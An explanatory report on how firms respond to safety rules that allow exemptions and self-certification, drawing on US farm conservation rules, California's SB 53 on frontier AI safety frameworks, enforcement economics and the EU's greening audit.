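# How firms respond to mandated safety rules that allow exemptions and self-certification

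## What these schemes are and what firms can do in response

Many safety and environmental laws require firms to adopt a practice or follow a plan, but exempt some firms or situations and let firms certify for themselves that they comply or are exempt. American farm policy has worked this way since 1985. A farmer who grows annually tilled crops on highly erodible land must follow an approved conservation plan, and no farmer may drain a wetland to plant such crops. Farmers who break these rules can lose federal payments, farm loans and crop insurance subsidies. Farmers certify their own compliance on a signed form, and federal staff inspect a small sample of farms. The purposes stated in the regulation, *Highly Erodible Land Conservation and Wetland Conservation* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), include reducing soil loss, improving water quality and preserving wetlands.

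### The parts of a scheme

A compliance scheme consists of a requirement, exemptions, certification, checks and penalties. The requirement for erodible land is a "conservation system", a set of practices that suits local conditions and substantially reduces erosion. The regulation leaves the choice of practices to the farmer and the local officials who approve the plan.

Exemptions come in three kinds, and the *Exemption* section of the farm regulation in the eCFR has examples of each. A size threshold is a limit on something such as revenue, herd size or computing power, below which a rule does not apply. For erodible land the limit is two acres, provided the crop is not for sale. A carve-out is a situation or activity that a rule's wording leaves out for every firm. For instance, a farmer may keep cropping a wetland that someone drained and planted before 23 December 1985, and may drain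 a wetland today to plant a vineyard, because vines are not an annually tilled crop.

A waiver is an official decision to excuse a particular firm from a duty or a penalty. The Farm Service Agency, which administers most of the payments, can excuse a farmer who broke the rules in good faith and corrects the violation within a year. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, which has the soil and wetland specialists, can let a farmer depart from the plan temporarily to deal with bad weather, pests or disease. If it does not answer such a request within 30 days, the request is normally granted automatically, without an official's decision.

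Self-certification is a firm's own declaration, accepted as proof, that it complies or is exempt. Farmers make theirs on a two-page form, the Farm Service Agency's *Highly Erodible Land Conservation (HELC) and Wetland Conservation (WC) Certification* (2014). They answer yes or no to questions about new drainage, land clearing and levelling, and tick a box if they fall outside the rules, as would a beekeeper who owns no farmland and keeps hives on other people's land. They then sign that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The certification lasts until the farmer revokes it or officials find a violation, though a farmer whose operations change must file a new one. By signing, the farmer also allows inspectors to enter the farm and agrees to refund payments after a violation.

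Checks can be inspections by the regulator or audits by a third party, which is neither the firm nor the regulator. Penalties range from fines to the loss of public money, as here.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose a state wants to reduce manure in a river, so it requires every dairy with 300 or more cows to write and follow a manure plan. Farmers may depart from the plan in an emergency, and each January they sign a form stating that they complied or were exempt. In this hypothetical example, five neighbouring farms each respond differently.

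- **Changing conduct.** The first farmer builds a storage tank, stops spreading manure in winter and spreads it in spring, when the crop can take it up. Less of it reaches the river.
- **Paper compliance.** The second buys a template plan from a consultant. Under the plan, manure goes out "when conditions are suitable", and the farmer finds conditions suitable whenever the yard is full, as he did before the law. This is meeting the formal terms of a rule without the change in conduct that its goal needs.
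- **Arranging to fall outside the rule.** The third has 320 cows. She puts half of them in her son's name, and on paper there are now two farms of 160, sharing one yard and one slurry pit.
- **Claiming an exemption.** The fourth declares an emergency after heavy rain and spreads outside his plan. In a year of floods that is what the legislators had in mind. He does it every winter.
- **Undetected violation.** The fifth has a sound plan, ignores it, spreads on frozen ground and signs the form. Nobody comes to look.

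In all five cases the regulator has a signed form and no recorded violation. More inspections would expose the fifth farmer, and perhaps the fourth if someone compared the emergencies he claimed with weather records. They would do little about the second, because he follows his plan exactly, and only a rule on what plans must contain could change what he does. The third has changed the facts that decide whether the rule applies to her, so legislators would have to address her case through how they define a farm.

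The responses also overlap. If the third farmer had sold 25 cows instead of splitting the herd, she would still have escaped the rule, but with slightly less manure to spread. An honest claim to a well-drafted exemption does no harm to the law's goal. A firm's choice of response depends largely on how much each would cost and how likely the firm is to be caught.

The officials who drafted the American farm regulation clearly expected some of these responses. Under the eCFR text, farmers cannot use the two-acre exemption to get around the conservation rules. An applicant can also lose benefits because of violations by "affiliated persons", who include spouses, minor children and many business partners. The government can withhold payments from anyone who adopts a "scheme or device" to evade the rules, such as creating new entities to conceal an interest in a farm. These provisions apply to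 the third, fourth and fifth responses. To prevent paper compliance, the regulation relies on local officials to reject weak plans.

### Why legislators accept the risk

One reason is that firms know more than regulators about their own operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the state's law on advanced AI, quotes an expert group convened by the governor, which held that AI laboratories have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. The same passage recalls that tobacco companies also knew more than anyone else about their product and hid what they knew. Firms' greater knowledge is therefore a reason to let them write their own plans, but also to make them disclose the basis for those plans.

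Sites also differ. A practice that holds soil on a steep field may be pointless on a flat one, so a single national instruction would be wrong for many farms. The American regulation therefore requires plans based on local conditions and lets farmers revise them freely as long as the level of soil protection stays the same.

Inspection is also costly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the conservation service's yearly sample covers about 1 percent of the tracts under the wetland rules, and officials said they lacked the resources to check more. As a result, many tracts go unchecked for years, according to GAO's *Farm Programs* (2021). Self-certification is a poor substitute for a visit, but most farms aren't visited in most years. It at least puts a signed statement on file for every farm, and the signature makes it harder for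 a farmer to plead ignorance later.

The usual argument for size thresholds is that rules burden small firms more, because much of the cost of a plan is fixed. If the manure plan in the invented example cost $15,000 to prepare, it would cost $5 a cow on a farm with 3,000 cows and $300 a cow on a farm with 50, even though the small farm has far less manure that could leak. California's legislators gave a similar reason when they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier of AI research.

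Politics also shapes exemptions, so not all of them are carefully designed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's backers responded to objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the size threshold, lowering the maximum penalty and adding several exemptions.

### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

That bill applies a compliance scheme to safety frameworks, which AI companies had already begun to write voluntarily. A safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The first appeared in 2023, and by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change these documents over time, mentions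 frameworks called the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework.

A typical framework names a few dangers, most often help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models acting on their own in harmful ways. It describes the tests the developer will run for such abilities, the results that will count as alarming, and the protective steps that will follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test and how much they promise to do, with some frameworks providing for deleting a dangerous model and others only for pausing its development.

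A law that builds on such documents is a form of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan without prescribing the means or the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that two jurisdictions had adopted such a law by the end of 2025. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed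 specifically at frontier AI safety.

The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers already published voluntary frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeds a set limit.

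| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Before or at release |
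| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played | Large developers | In the same report |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

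The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

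A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections that follow, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The act does not prescribe an approach to any of the ten, so a developer must state its danger threshold but may set it wherever it likes. Once the framework is public, however, breaking it is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

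Unlike the farm scheme, SB 53 has no waiver procedure and no certificate like the farmer's form. The nearest thing to self-certification is the report on each new model, in which a large developer summarises what it did to fulfil its framework. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check that summary. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to have an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

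### Formal compliance and progress toward the goal

Formal compliance is the extent to which the firms covered by a rule meet its terms. Progress toward the goal is the change in the harm that the law is meant to reduce. A scheme can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, two valleys might each have 100 dairies covered by the manure rule. In the first, 98 farms follow template plans that permit whatever they did before, and the river stays as dirty as it was. In the second, only 60 farms comply, but they include the ten largest, which have built storage tanks, and pollution falls by a third. A regulator who counted signed plans would prefer the first valley. The count would also miss any farm that had dropped below the size threshold, because the rule would no longer apply to it.

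Real figures are harder to interpret because harm can fall for other reasons. *Environmental Compliance in U.S. Agricultural Policy* (Claassen, Breneman and colleagues, 2004) found that erosion had fallen on land subject to the farm rules, but also on land that was not. Some of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the rules, and only the additional reduction can be credited to them. Formal compliance can be uncertain too. In a 2003 report, GAO concluded that weak oversight of inspections cast doubt on the high compliance rate that the conservation service was reporting.

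It is hard to say what SB 53's goal is in the first place. The legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. A developer that publishes an honest and complete framework mostly meets the goal of transparency. But the framework lowers the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that it leads the developer to test, protect or hold back a model when it otherwise would not have.

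## Predicting what a firm will do

Economists usually start by treating a fine as a cost of doing business. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a review of research on enforcement, traces this approach to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. In the simplest version, a firm complies if complying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. By adding a few terms, economists can also predict when a firm will actually comply rather than comply only on paper.

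### The firm's calculation

Let C be the cost of real compliance and c the cost of paper compliance, such as the price of a template plan. A firm that settles for paper saves C − c, but it risks a penalty. A check comes with probability p. If the firm hasn't made the real change, the check detects the failure with probability d. The regulator then imposes a penalty F, unless it grants a waiver, which happens with probability w. Real compliance pays when the expected penalty is at least as large as the saving:

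p × d × (1 − w) × F ≥ C − c

Suppose real compliance costs 100, complying only on paper costs 10, and the penalty for doing so is 500. The firm saves 90 by complying only on paper, so the expected penalty has to reach 90 to deter this, which requires an 18% chance of being penalized.

| Quality of checks and use of waivers | Expected penalty once a check takes place | Probability of a check needed for real compliance to pay |
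|---|---|---|
| Checks detect every failure, no waivers | 500 | 0.18 |
| Checks detect every failure, 80% of penalties waived | 100 | 0.90 |
| Checks miss half of failures, 80% of penalties waived | 50 | 1.8, which is impossible |

In the last row, paper compliance leaves the firm 40 better off even if an inspection is certain. With inspection certain, the penalty would have to be at least 900 to make real compliance the better choice. The inspection rate matters just as much as the penalty. If officials checked 1 percent of firms, roughly the rate under the American wetland rules, the penalty would have to be 9,000, even with perfect checks and no waivers.

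Because the terms are multiplied together, a regulator gains little by improving one while another is close to zero. For the dairy farmer with the permissive template plan, d is zero no matter how often an inspector visits, because what counts as a failure depends on the wording of the law as well as the inspector's skill.

Firms also differ in what compliance would cost them. If the expected penalty is 50, firms that would save less than 50 by complying only on paper make the real change, and the others don't. Raising the penalty to 60 affects only the firms whose saving is between 50 and 60, so the same increase in enforcement can change the behavior of many firms in one industry and few in another. A fine that grows with the violation also gives a firm that breaks a rule a reason to break it by less, which a flat fine does not.

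### How firms can change the odds

The calculation so far treats p, d, w and F as fixed, but firms can influence some of them. For example, a firm can't pay a penalty larger than its assets, and Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations have placed their riskiest activities in subsidiaries with few assets. This lowers the highest penalty a court could collect.

Firms can also make failures harder to find. A factory might add clean but useless areas for inspectors to sample, or buy the surrounding land so that inspectors with remote sensors have to stand further away. In a model that Heyes published in 1993, concealment becomes less worthwhile when inspections are more thorough, but more worthwhile when they are more frequent. More frequent inspections could therefore increase pollution once firms have adjusted. Heyes recommends fewer but more thorough inspections, particularly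 in industries where failures are easy to hide.

A firm caught breaking a rule can hire lawyers. William Reilly, when he headed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. In a model by the economist John Kambhu, a stricter standard can give a violator less reason to clean up. The stricter standard increases the fine, so the firm spends more on lawyers, who reduce the share of the fine that it actually pays. This result depends on the form of the fine in his model, but the same mechanism could weaken many rules that look tough.

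One remedy is to lower C, the cost of real compliance. In Nowell and Shogren's model, which Heyes also reviews, making legal waste disposal cheaper always reduced illegal dumping, while raising the fine could increase it by provoking more legal challenges. Lowering C narrows the gap between the costs of real and paper compliance without giving the firm anything new to challenge in court. A regulator can also narrow the gap by raising c, the cost of paper compliance, for instance by rejecting template plans.

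### Rewarding firms that confess

Since inspections are expensive, many laws make firms report on themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a lower penalty for firms that confess can reduce inspections without encouraging violations.

In an example with 1,000 firms, each firm has an 18 percent chance of being checked, checks never err, and the penalty is 500, so a violator can expect to lose 90. Officials carry out 180 checks, and the 200 firms that would gain more than 90 by violating do so. The regulator then offers to charge only 90 to any firm that reports its own violation. The 200 violators have nothing to lose by accepting, since they already expected to pay that much, and the other firms have no new reason to violate. Officials now need to check only the 800 firms that reported no violation, which at the same 18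 percent rate takes 144 checks instead of 180. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because a known charge replaces an uncertain penalty. Prompt reporting of something like a toxic spill also gives people a chance to limit the damage.

The arrangement depends on officials continuing to check firms that don't confess. If they stopped, the expected penalty would be zero and no firm would pay 90 to confess. In a version of the model with several kinds of offence, Kaplow and Shavell found that firms reporting no offence should face the highest chance of a check. This is a problem for self-certification, in which nearly every firm reports that nothing is wrong. A declaration of compliance can't replace a check the way a confession can, because an honest firm and a dishonest one would sign the same statement.

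The theory also assumes that processing a confession costs little compared with an inspection, and that officials can cut their work when someone confesses. They can't always do so. Police posted at a junction, for example, would still have to be there if some drivers reported their own illegal turns. Firms must know that they have broken the rule and judge their chances of detection correctly. An offer based on the average chance of detection won't tempt a firm that knows its violation is unusually well hidden. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small.

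Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) added unreliable monitoring, costly penalties and pollution that depends partly on chance. As Heyes summarises it, self-reporting in this setting lets officials audit firms less often but requires them to punish firms more often. Whether society gains depends on whether auditing or punishing costs more, and on how accurate the monitoring is.

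Livernois and McKenna (1996) argued in *Truth or Consequences* that lower fines for non-compliance can increase compliance when firms must report their own failures. For example, a firm that reports a broken filter has to repair it, while a firm that keeps quiet can leave it broken. If the fine for the breakdown is very high, firms keep quiet and more filters stay broken. The penalty for hiding a breakdown therefore has to be well above the fine for the breakdown itself.

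The EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves, has a less encouraging record. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting duties. One would expect this if firms disclose the violations that do them little harm to admit and keep quiet about the rest, though the comparison can't show how many serious violations firms found and hid.

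### Effort shifts to what officials can measure

Real and paper compliance can also compete for the same people's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed this kind of problem for a worker who divides effort among several tasks and whose burden depends on the total effort. The employer can't observe the effort directly and can only tie pay to imperfect measures of it. A stronger reward for one task then draws effort away from the others.

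Their main illustration is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for effort. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when some of the work can be measured well. They also recommended grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second.

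A regulator faces a similar problem. An AI developer might have ten safety staff who test models and write the documents the law requires. The regulator can see whether the documents are complete and on time, but it has no good way to judge the testing. If it raises the penalty for late documents and the developer moves three people from testing to writing, formal compliance improves but the models become less safe. The simple inequality doesn't account for this harm, because under it a weak scheme merely fails to change conduct.

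The developer could avoid this harm by hiring writers, and some documents improve the work they describe, as when a team explaining a test result finds a mistake in it. The model applies most clearly when staff are scarce and people who know nothing about the testing can do the paperwork well. The model also gives some reason for optimism, because a fixed wage makes sense only if people do some of their work properly without a reward for each part of it.

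### High compliance despite rare fines

Firms seem to comply with many environmental rules far more often than they would if fines were their main motive. The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this puzzle, now called the Harrington paradox, in 1988. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it found, and the penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. In Connecticut, according to Harrington's figures, as cited by Heyes, officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which comes to less than six dollars per violation when spread over all the violations known to officials.

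Harrington's own explanation keeps the assumption that firms care only about money. Suppose complying costs 100 a year, the law caps the penalty at 90, and an inspector visits every year. If the regulator fined every violation, no firm would comply, because paying 90 is cheaper. The regulator instead sorts firms into two groups. Firms that passed their last inspection pay no fine if they fail the next one, but they move to a second group, where a violation costs 90 and only passing an inspection gets them out. A firm that always violates stays in the second group and pays 90 every year, while one that alternates between complying and violating spends an average of 50. Firms therefore comply half the time and pay no fines, because leniency toward firms with a good record gives the others a stronger reason to comply.

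An alternative explanation, which Heyes and Rickman proposed in *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* (1999), is that a regulator may tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. If two rules each cost 15 to follow and each carry a maximum penalty of 10, a firm will break both. If the regulator agrees to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm spends 15 to avoid penalties of 20. The same deal would be a mistake with a firm that could follow both rules for 5 each, since it would have obeyed both anyway.

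*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's explanation depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants were moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their compliance did not change as sharply between conditions as the theory predicts.

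The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. Regulators generally count a firm as compliant until they show otherwise, and Heyes cites a 1979 GAO estimate that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found the familiar pattern of infrequent inspections, few fines and few serious violations in Norway. When violations were separated by gravity, minor ones were common and met with little enforcement, while serious ones were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. This fits the ordinary inequality quite well, though an average fine can hide it if most of the cases are trivial.

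### Reputation, habit and professional norms

Other researchers doubt that most managers are thinking about expected fines. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in a study of paper mills, note that scholars outside economics have attributed high compliance to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage it. Customers, investors and employees may also punish a firm that pollutes, and managers may copy what other firms in the industry do. Some managers are honest out of habit. Heyes points out that economists' estimates of self-reporting typically imply that some would occur even without enforcement.

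These motives fit into the inequality as an extra benefit of real compliance. In the worst row of the table, the expected penalty was 50 against a saving of 90, even though a check was certain. If real compliance were also worth 40 to the firm in reputation or in its staff's self-respect, the two sides would balance.

Outsiders can reward real compliance only if they can distinguish it from compliance on paper. A customer who reads a firm's safety plan can't tell whether the firm follows it. The firm's engineers usually know, so professional norms may encourage compliance even when concern for reputation doesn't. A rule that protects staff who speak out, as SB 53 does, makes use of what they know.

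Penalties can also weaken the other motives for complying. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance, and in which small financial incentives made people less willing to do the right thing unprompted. A modest fine could be worse than none if managers come to see it as the price of breaking the rule. Regulators still need penalties for firms that want only the cheapest paperwork that will pass, because those firms respond to little else. Firms that already want to comply need advice and clear rules more than threats.

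### When courts accept the paperwork as proof

The inequality assumes that someone outside the firm decides what compliance means. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* that, in American employment law, firms' own practices also shape the courts' idea of compliance. They call this legal endogeneity.

When a law forbids discrimination but doesn't spell out what an employer must do, employers respond by setting up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These structures spread until most respectable firms have them, and people inside the firms, and eventually judges, come to regard them as signs of fair treatment. A judge may then give an employer credit for having a grievance procedure without asking closely whether employees dare to use it or whether complaints lead to anything.

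This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The personnel managers may believe in their procedures, and a judge who has seen the same policy in a hundred cases can reasonably think of it as normal good practice. Some structures do work, and a complaints office with real independence can change how managers behave. The problem arises when courts stop distinguishing structures that work from those that exist only for show.

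Edelman and colleagues studied courts, but inspectors and auditors could easily fall into the same habit, especially when they have little time and the paperwork is easy to check. In the inequality, d then falls toward zero for any firm with the expected structures. This can be hard to reverse, because by then firms have invested in those structures and can cite rulings that approved them. A regulator who wants to prevent it has to ask for evidence of results early, before the industry's habits become the accepted standard. For grievance procedures, the regulator could ask how many complaints employees made and what happened to those employees.

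### How a weak rule can reduce safety

When several firms contribute to a product in turn, a rule for one of them changes what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two such firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, then a specialist, such as a health-care company, adapts it and sells the result. Each can invest in performance and safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement, and they share the revenue in a fixed proportion. Before they start, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both.

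In the simplest case, the firms split the revenue equally and the market values safety and performance equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, which the product already exceeds, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must supply the full 0.4 to sell anything. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it avoids a cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises. The product reaches the market at 0.4, less safe than it would be without the law.

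In this case, a requirement below 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety. Above 0.5, the rule would start to work as intended, although firms in the model abandon the product if the requirements become too costly.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, there is always some weak requirement that reduces safety when it applies only to the specialist, provided that both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, the effect persisted even when the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning of the rule. The effect doesn't occur if the rule applies only to the developer.

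Requirements for both firms can work much better. In the same simple case, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist doubles the product's safety and raises each firm's net return on safety from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither firm would invest this much on the other's promise alone, since each would do better by investing less. The law binds both firms, so both could sensibly support it.

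These results show that a weak rule can backfire, but not how often it happens or how large the loss would be. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, so they leave out competition. They also treat safety as a single quantity that the specialist can only increase, although adapting a model can damage its safeguards. Most importantly for compliance schemes, the proofs assume a regulator who observes safety perfectly and punishes every shortfall severely, so they rule out firms that comply only on paper.

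The model is most relevant to deciding whom to exempt. Exempting developers of general-purpose AI models while setting a weak rule for the companies that adapt them would come close to the conditions under which safety falls in the model. SB 53 differs because it places its duties on the developers that train the most powerful AI models.

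## Choosing whether to require a practice, a plan or a result

Laufer and colleagues assumed that a regulator can measure safety and set a minimum for it. Often nobody can measure it cheaply or soon enough, so legislators must regulate what a firm does or how it plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare the three options in *Management-Based Regulation*. For the dairies and the river, the state could require a practice, such as a tank that holds six months of slurry; a plan, as in the earlier example; or a result, such as a limit on the nitrogen in the water leaving each farm.

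### What the regulator has to know

Before requiring a practice, a regulator has to know that it works at nearly every firm the rule covers. American and Canadian regulators, for example, require operators of steel pipelines to run a low-voltage current through the pipe, which prevents external corrosion under a wide range of conditions, according to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Where firms differ more, a single practice suits fewer of them, and firms have little reason to look for a better method if using it wouldn't satisfy the rule.

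To require a result, the regulator has to decide how much harm is acceptable and then measure it. Firms can look for the cheapest way to comply, so Coglianese and Lazer expect this kind of rule to cost less than a required practice wherever measurement is feasible. But a measure can improve without any improvement in what it is meant to track. For example, the European Union tracks permanent grassland, which stores carbon, as a share of the farmland declared for subsidies. *Greening* (European Court of Auditors, 2017) found that this share had risen by 1.5 percentage points in about a decade, while the area of declared grassland had shrunk by more than 3 million hectares. The share rose mainly because total declared farmland had shrunk even faster.

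Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring plans is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly, because firms' greater knowledge matters most then. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller 2004), a progress report on research into toxic chemicals, adds that uncertainty about the size of the risk also favours plans. But when the regulator can't measure the result or name the right practice, it will probably also struggle to recognise a good plan.

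| Requirement | What the regulator must know | What an inspector can check | Paper compliance it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Which practice works at nearly all firms | Whether the practice is in place | Choosing the permitted option that changes least |
| Plan | What a good plan contains, and enough about the firm to notice omissions | The plan and the records, and conduct only during a visit | Template plans, missing hazards, convenient assumptions |
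| Result | How much harm to accept and how to measure it | The measured result | Improving the measurement and not the outcome |

Regulators often combine required practices, plans and results. Excavators and ploughs damage pipelines, so the American pipeline regulator requires every operator to take part in a system that lets people check for pipes before they dig. Each operator must also write its own damage prevention programme, because the danger depends partly on what surrounds the pipe.

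### Greening: practices that farmers had already adopted

In 2015 the EU began paying farmers for three practices intended to improve soil, store carbon and protect wildlife. This "green payment" cost 12 billion euros a year, or 30 percent of all direct payments to farmers, and averaged about 80 euros a hectare. Every farmer who claimed direct payments had to apply for it. The rules were as follows:

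- Farms with more than 10 hectares of arable land had to grow at least two crops, and farms with more than 30 hectares at least three. The main crop could cover no more than 75 percent of the arable land.
- Governments had to maintain the share of permanent grassland. If it fell by more than 5 percent, they had to make farmers restore grassland that they had converted to other uses. Farmers could not plough the most environmentally sensitive grassland at all.
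- Farms with more than 15 hectares of arable land had to devote the equivalent of 5 percent of it to "ecological focus areas", such as fallow land, hedges or nitrogen-fixing crops. EU law listed 19 types, and each government chose which of them to allow.

Besides setting these size thresholds, the law exempted members of a simplified scheme for small farmers, farms that grew only permanent crops, and organic farms, which counted as green by definition. Farms with a high share of grassland did not have to diversify their crops or create focus areas. Exempt farmers still received the money. Those free of every obligation made up 65 percent of recipients but worked only about 16 percent of the land in the payment system. The exemptions therefore can't explain why so little changed on the remaining land.

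The auditors compared what a sample of farms did in 2014, the last year before greening, with what they did in 2015. Most had changed nothing, because they were exempt or already met the requirements. Farms that had to change did so on about 15 percent of their arable land for crop diversification and about 4 percent for focus areas. Each practice changed about 1 percent of all EU farmland.

The auditors' better-known figure of about 5 percent comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Using an economic model that also covered grassland, the Centre estimated that greening changed farming practice on 4.5 percent of EU farmland. The two methods are quite different, so their rough agreement makes the low figure more credible.

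The Commission's main indicator stood at 73 percent in 2015. It counted all the land of any farm with at least one greening obligation, even if the obligation applied to a single field. Raising the required focus area from 5 to 7 percent would not have changed the indicator, and officials could have estimated it before any farmer had done anything.

The auditors mainly blamed undemanding requirements. Before greening began, only about 1.8 percent of EU farmland did not meet the crop diversification rule. In Poland, features and practices that already existed in 2014 would have met the focus area requirement with 30 percent to spare. Farmers could therefore truthfully report that they followed the rules without changing their practices.

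The Commission had warned in 2011 that letting farmers choose from a list of measures would lead them to pick those they already followed or those that cost least. Its original proposal was stricter and had fewer exemptions, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments weakened it without reducing the budget. Governments then used the choices left to them mostly to save work for farmers and officials. Spain gave up plans to include landscape features, despite their environmental value, because recording them all on its maps would have been slow and difficult. By 2016, 58 percent of the declared focus area was land in production, mainly under nitrogen-fixing crops and catch crops, which farmers sow between main crops. Two studies cited by the auditors found that these do little for biodiversity, though they can help soil and water.

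The Commission also proposed a weaker rule partly because it was easier to check. Farmers would have to grow several crops on the same farm at once (diversification) rather than change the crop on each field from year to year (rotation). Rotation does more for soil, but inspectors would have had to follow each field over several years while fields changed shape and owners. Under diversification, a farmer could comply while growing wheat on the same field every year, as long as enough of the other land carried something else.

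In its reply, the Commission argued that the amount of land that changed is too narrow a measure, because a rule can also stop farmers from removing hedges or ploughing up grassland as farming becomes more intensive. It added that greening had required 13 percent of holdings to make changes for crop diversification and 37 percent for focus areas, and that the benefits reach beyond the land that changed. The auditors accepted this last point, since a strip of wild flowers can support pollinators in neighbouring fields. The Commission also expected a ban on pesticides in focus areas from 2018 to improve results.

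The argument about preservation is sound in principle, since a comparison of 2014 with 2015 can't detect a hedge that a farmer would otherwise have removed in 2018. But farmers under the focus area rule declared about twice the area they needed, so on average they could have given up nearly half of it and still complied. The rule therefore protected much less than they declared.

The EU ended the green payment after 2022. Since 2023 it has made versions of the three practices a basic condition of direct payments, and it funds separate "eco-schemes" for farmers who volunteer to do more. The auditors had recommended a similar system, with basic standards for everyone who receives payments and extra money for targeted programmes that go further.

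### Requiring firms to plan, to follow the plan, or both

Requiring a plan avoids imposing one practice on every site, but the regulator must still decide whether to make the firm carry the plan out. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice with a simple model. Suppose a factory sees a 10 percent chance that studying its processes will reveal a saving of $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 to the factory, so if it costs $150,000, the factory won't do it voluntarily. An expected penalty of slightly more than $50,000 for having no plan would make the study worthwhile, and the factory would carry out any profitable project it found without further pressure.

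The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify their plan, but they don't have to carry it out. In a survey published in 1997, about 80 percent of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

The approach fails if the useful measures cost the firm money. Suppose the study also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a $2 million safety measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the factory to adopt it. The expected value of the study falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, so the factory would prefer not to do the study even if it were free. A regulator that requires firms to carry out their plans therefore also has to require them to make plans.

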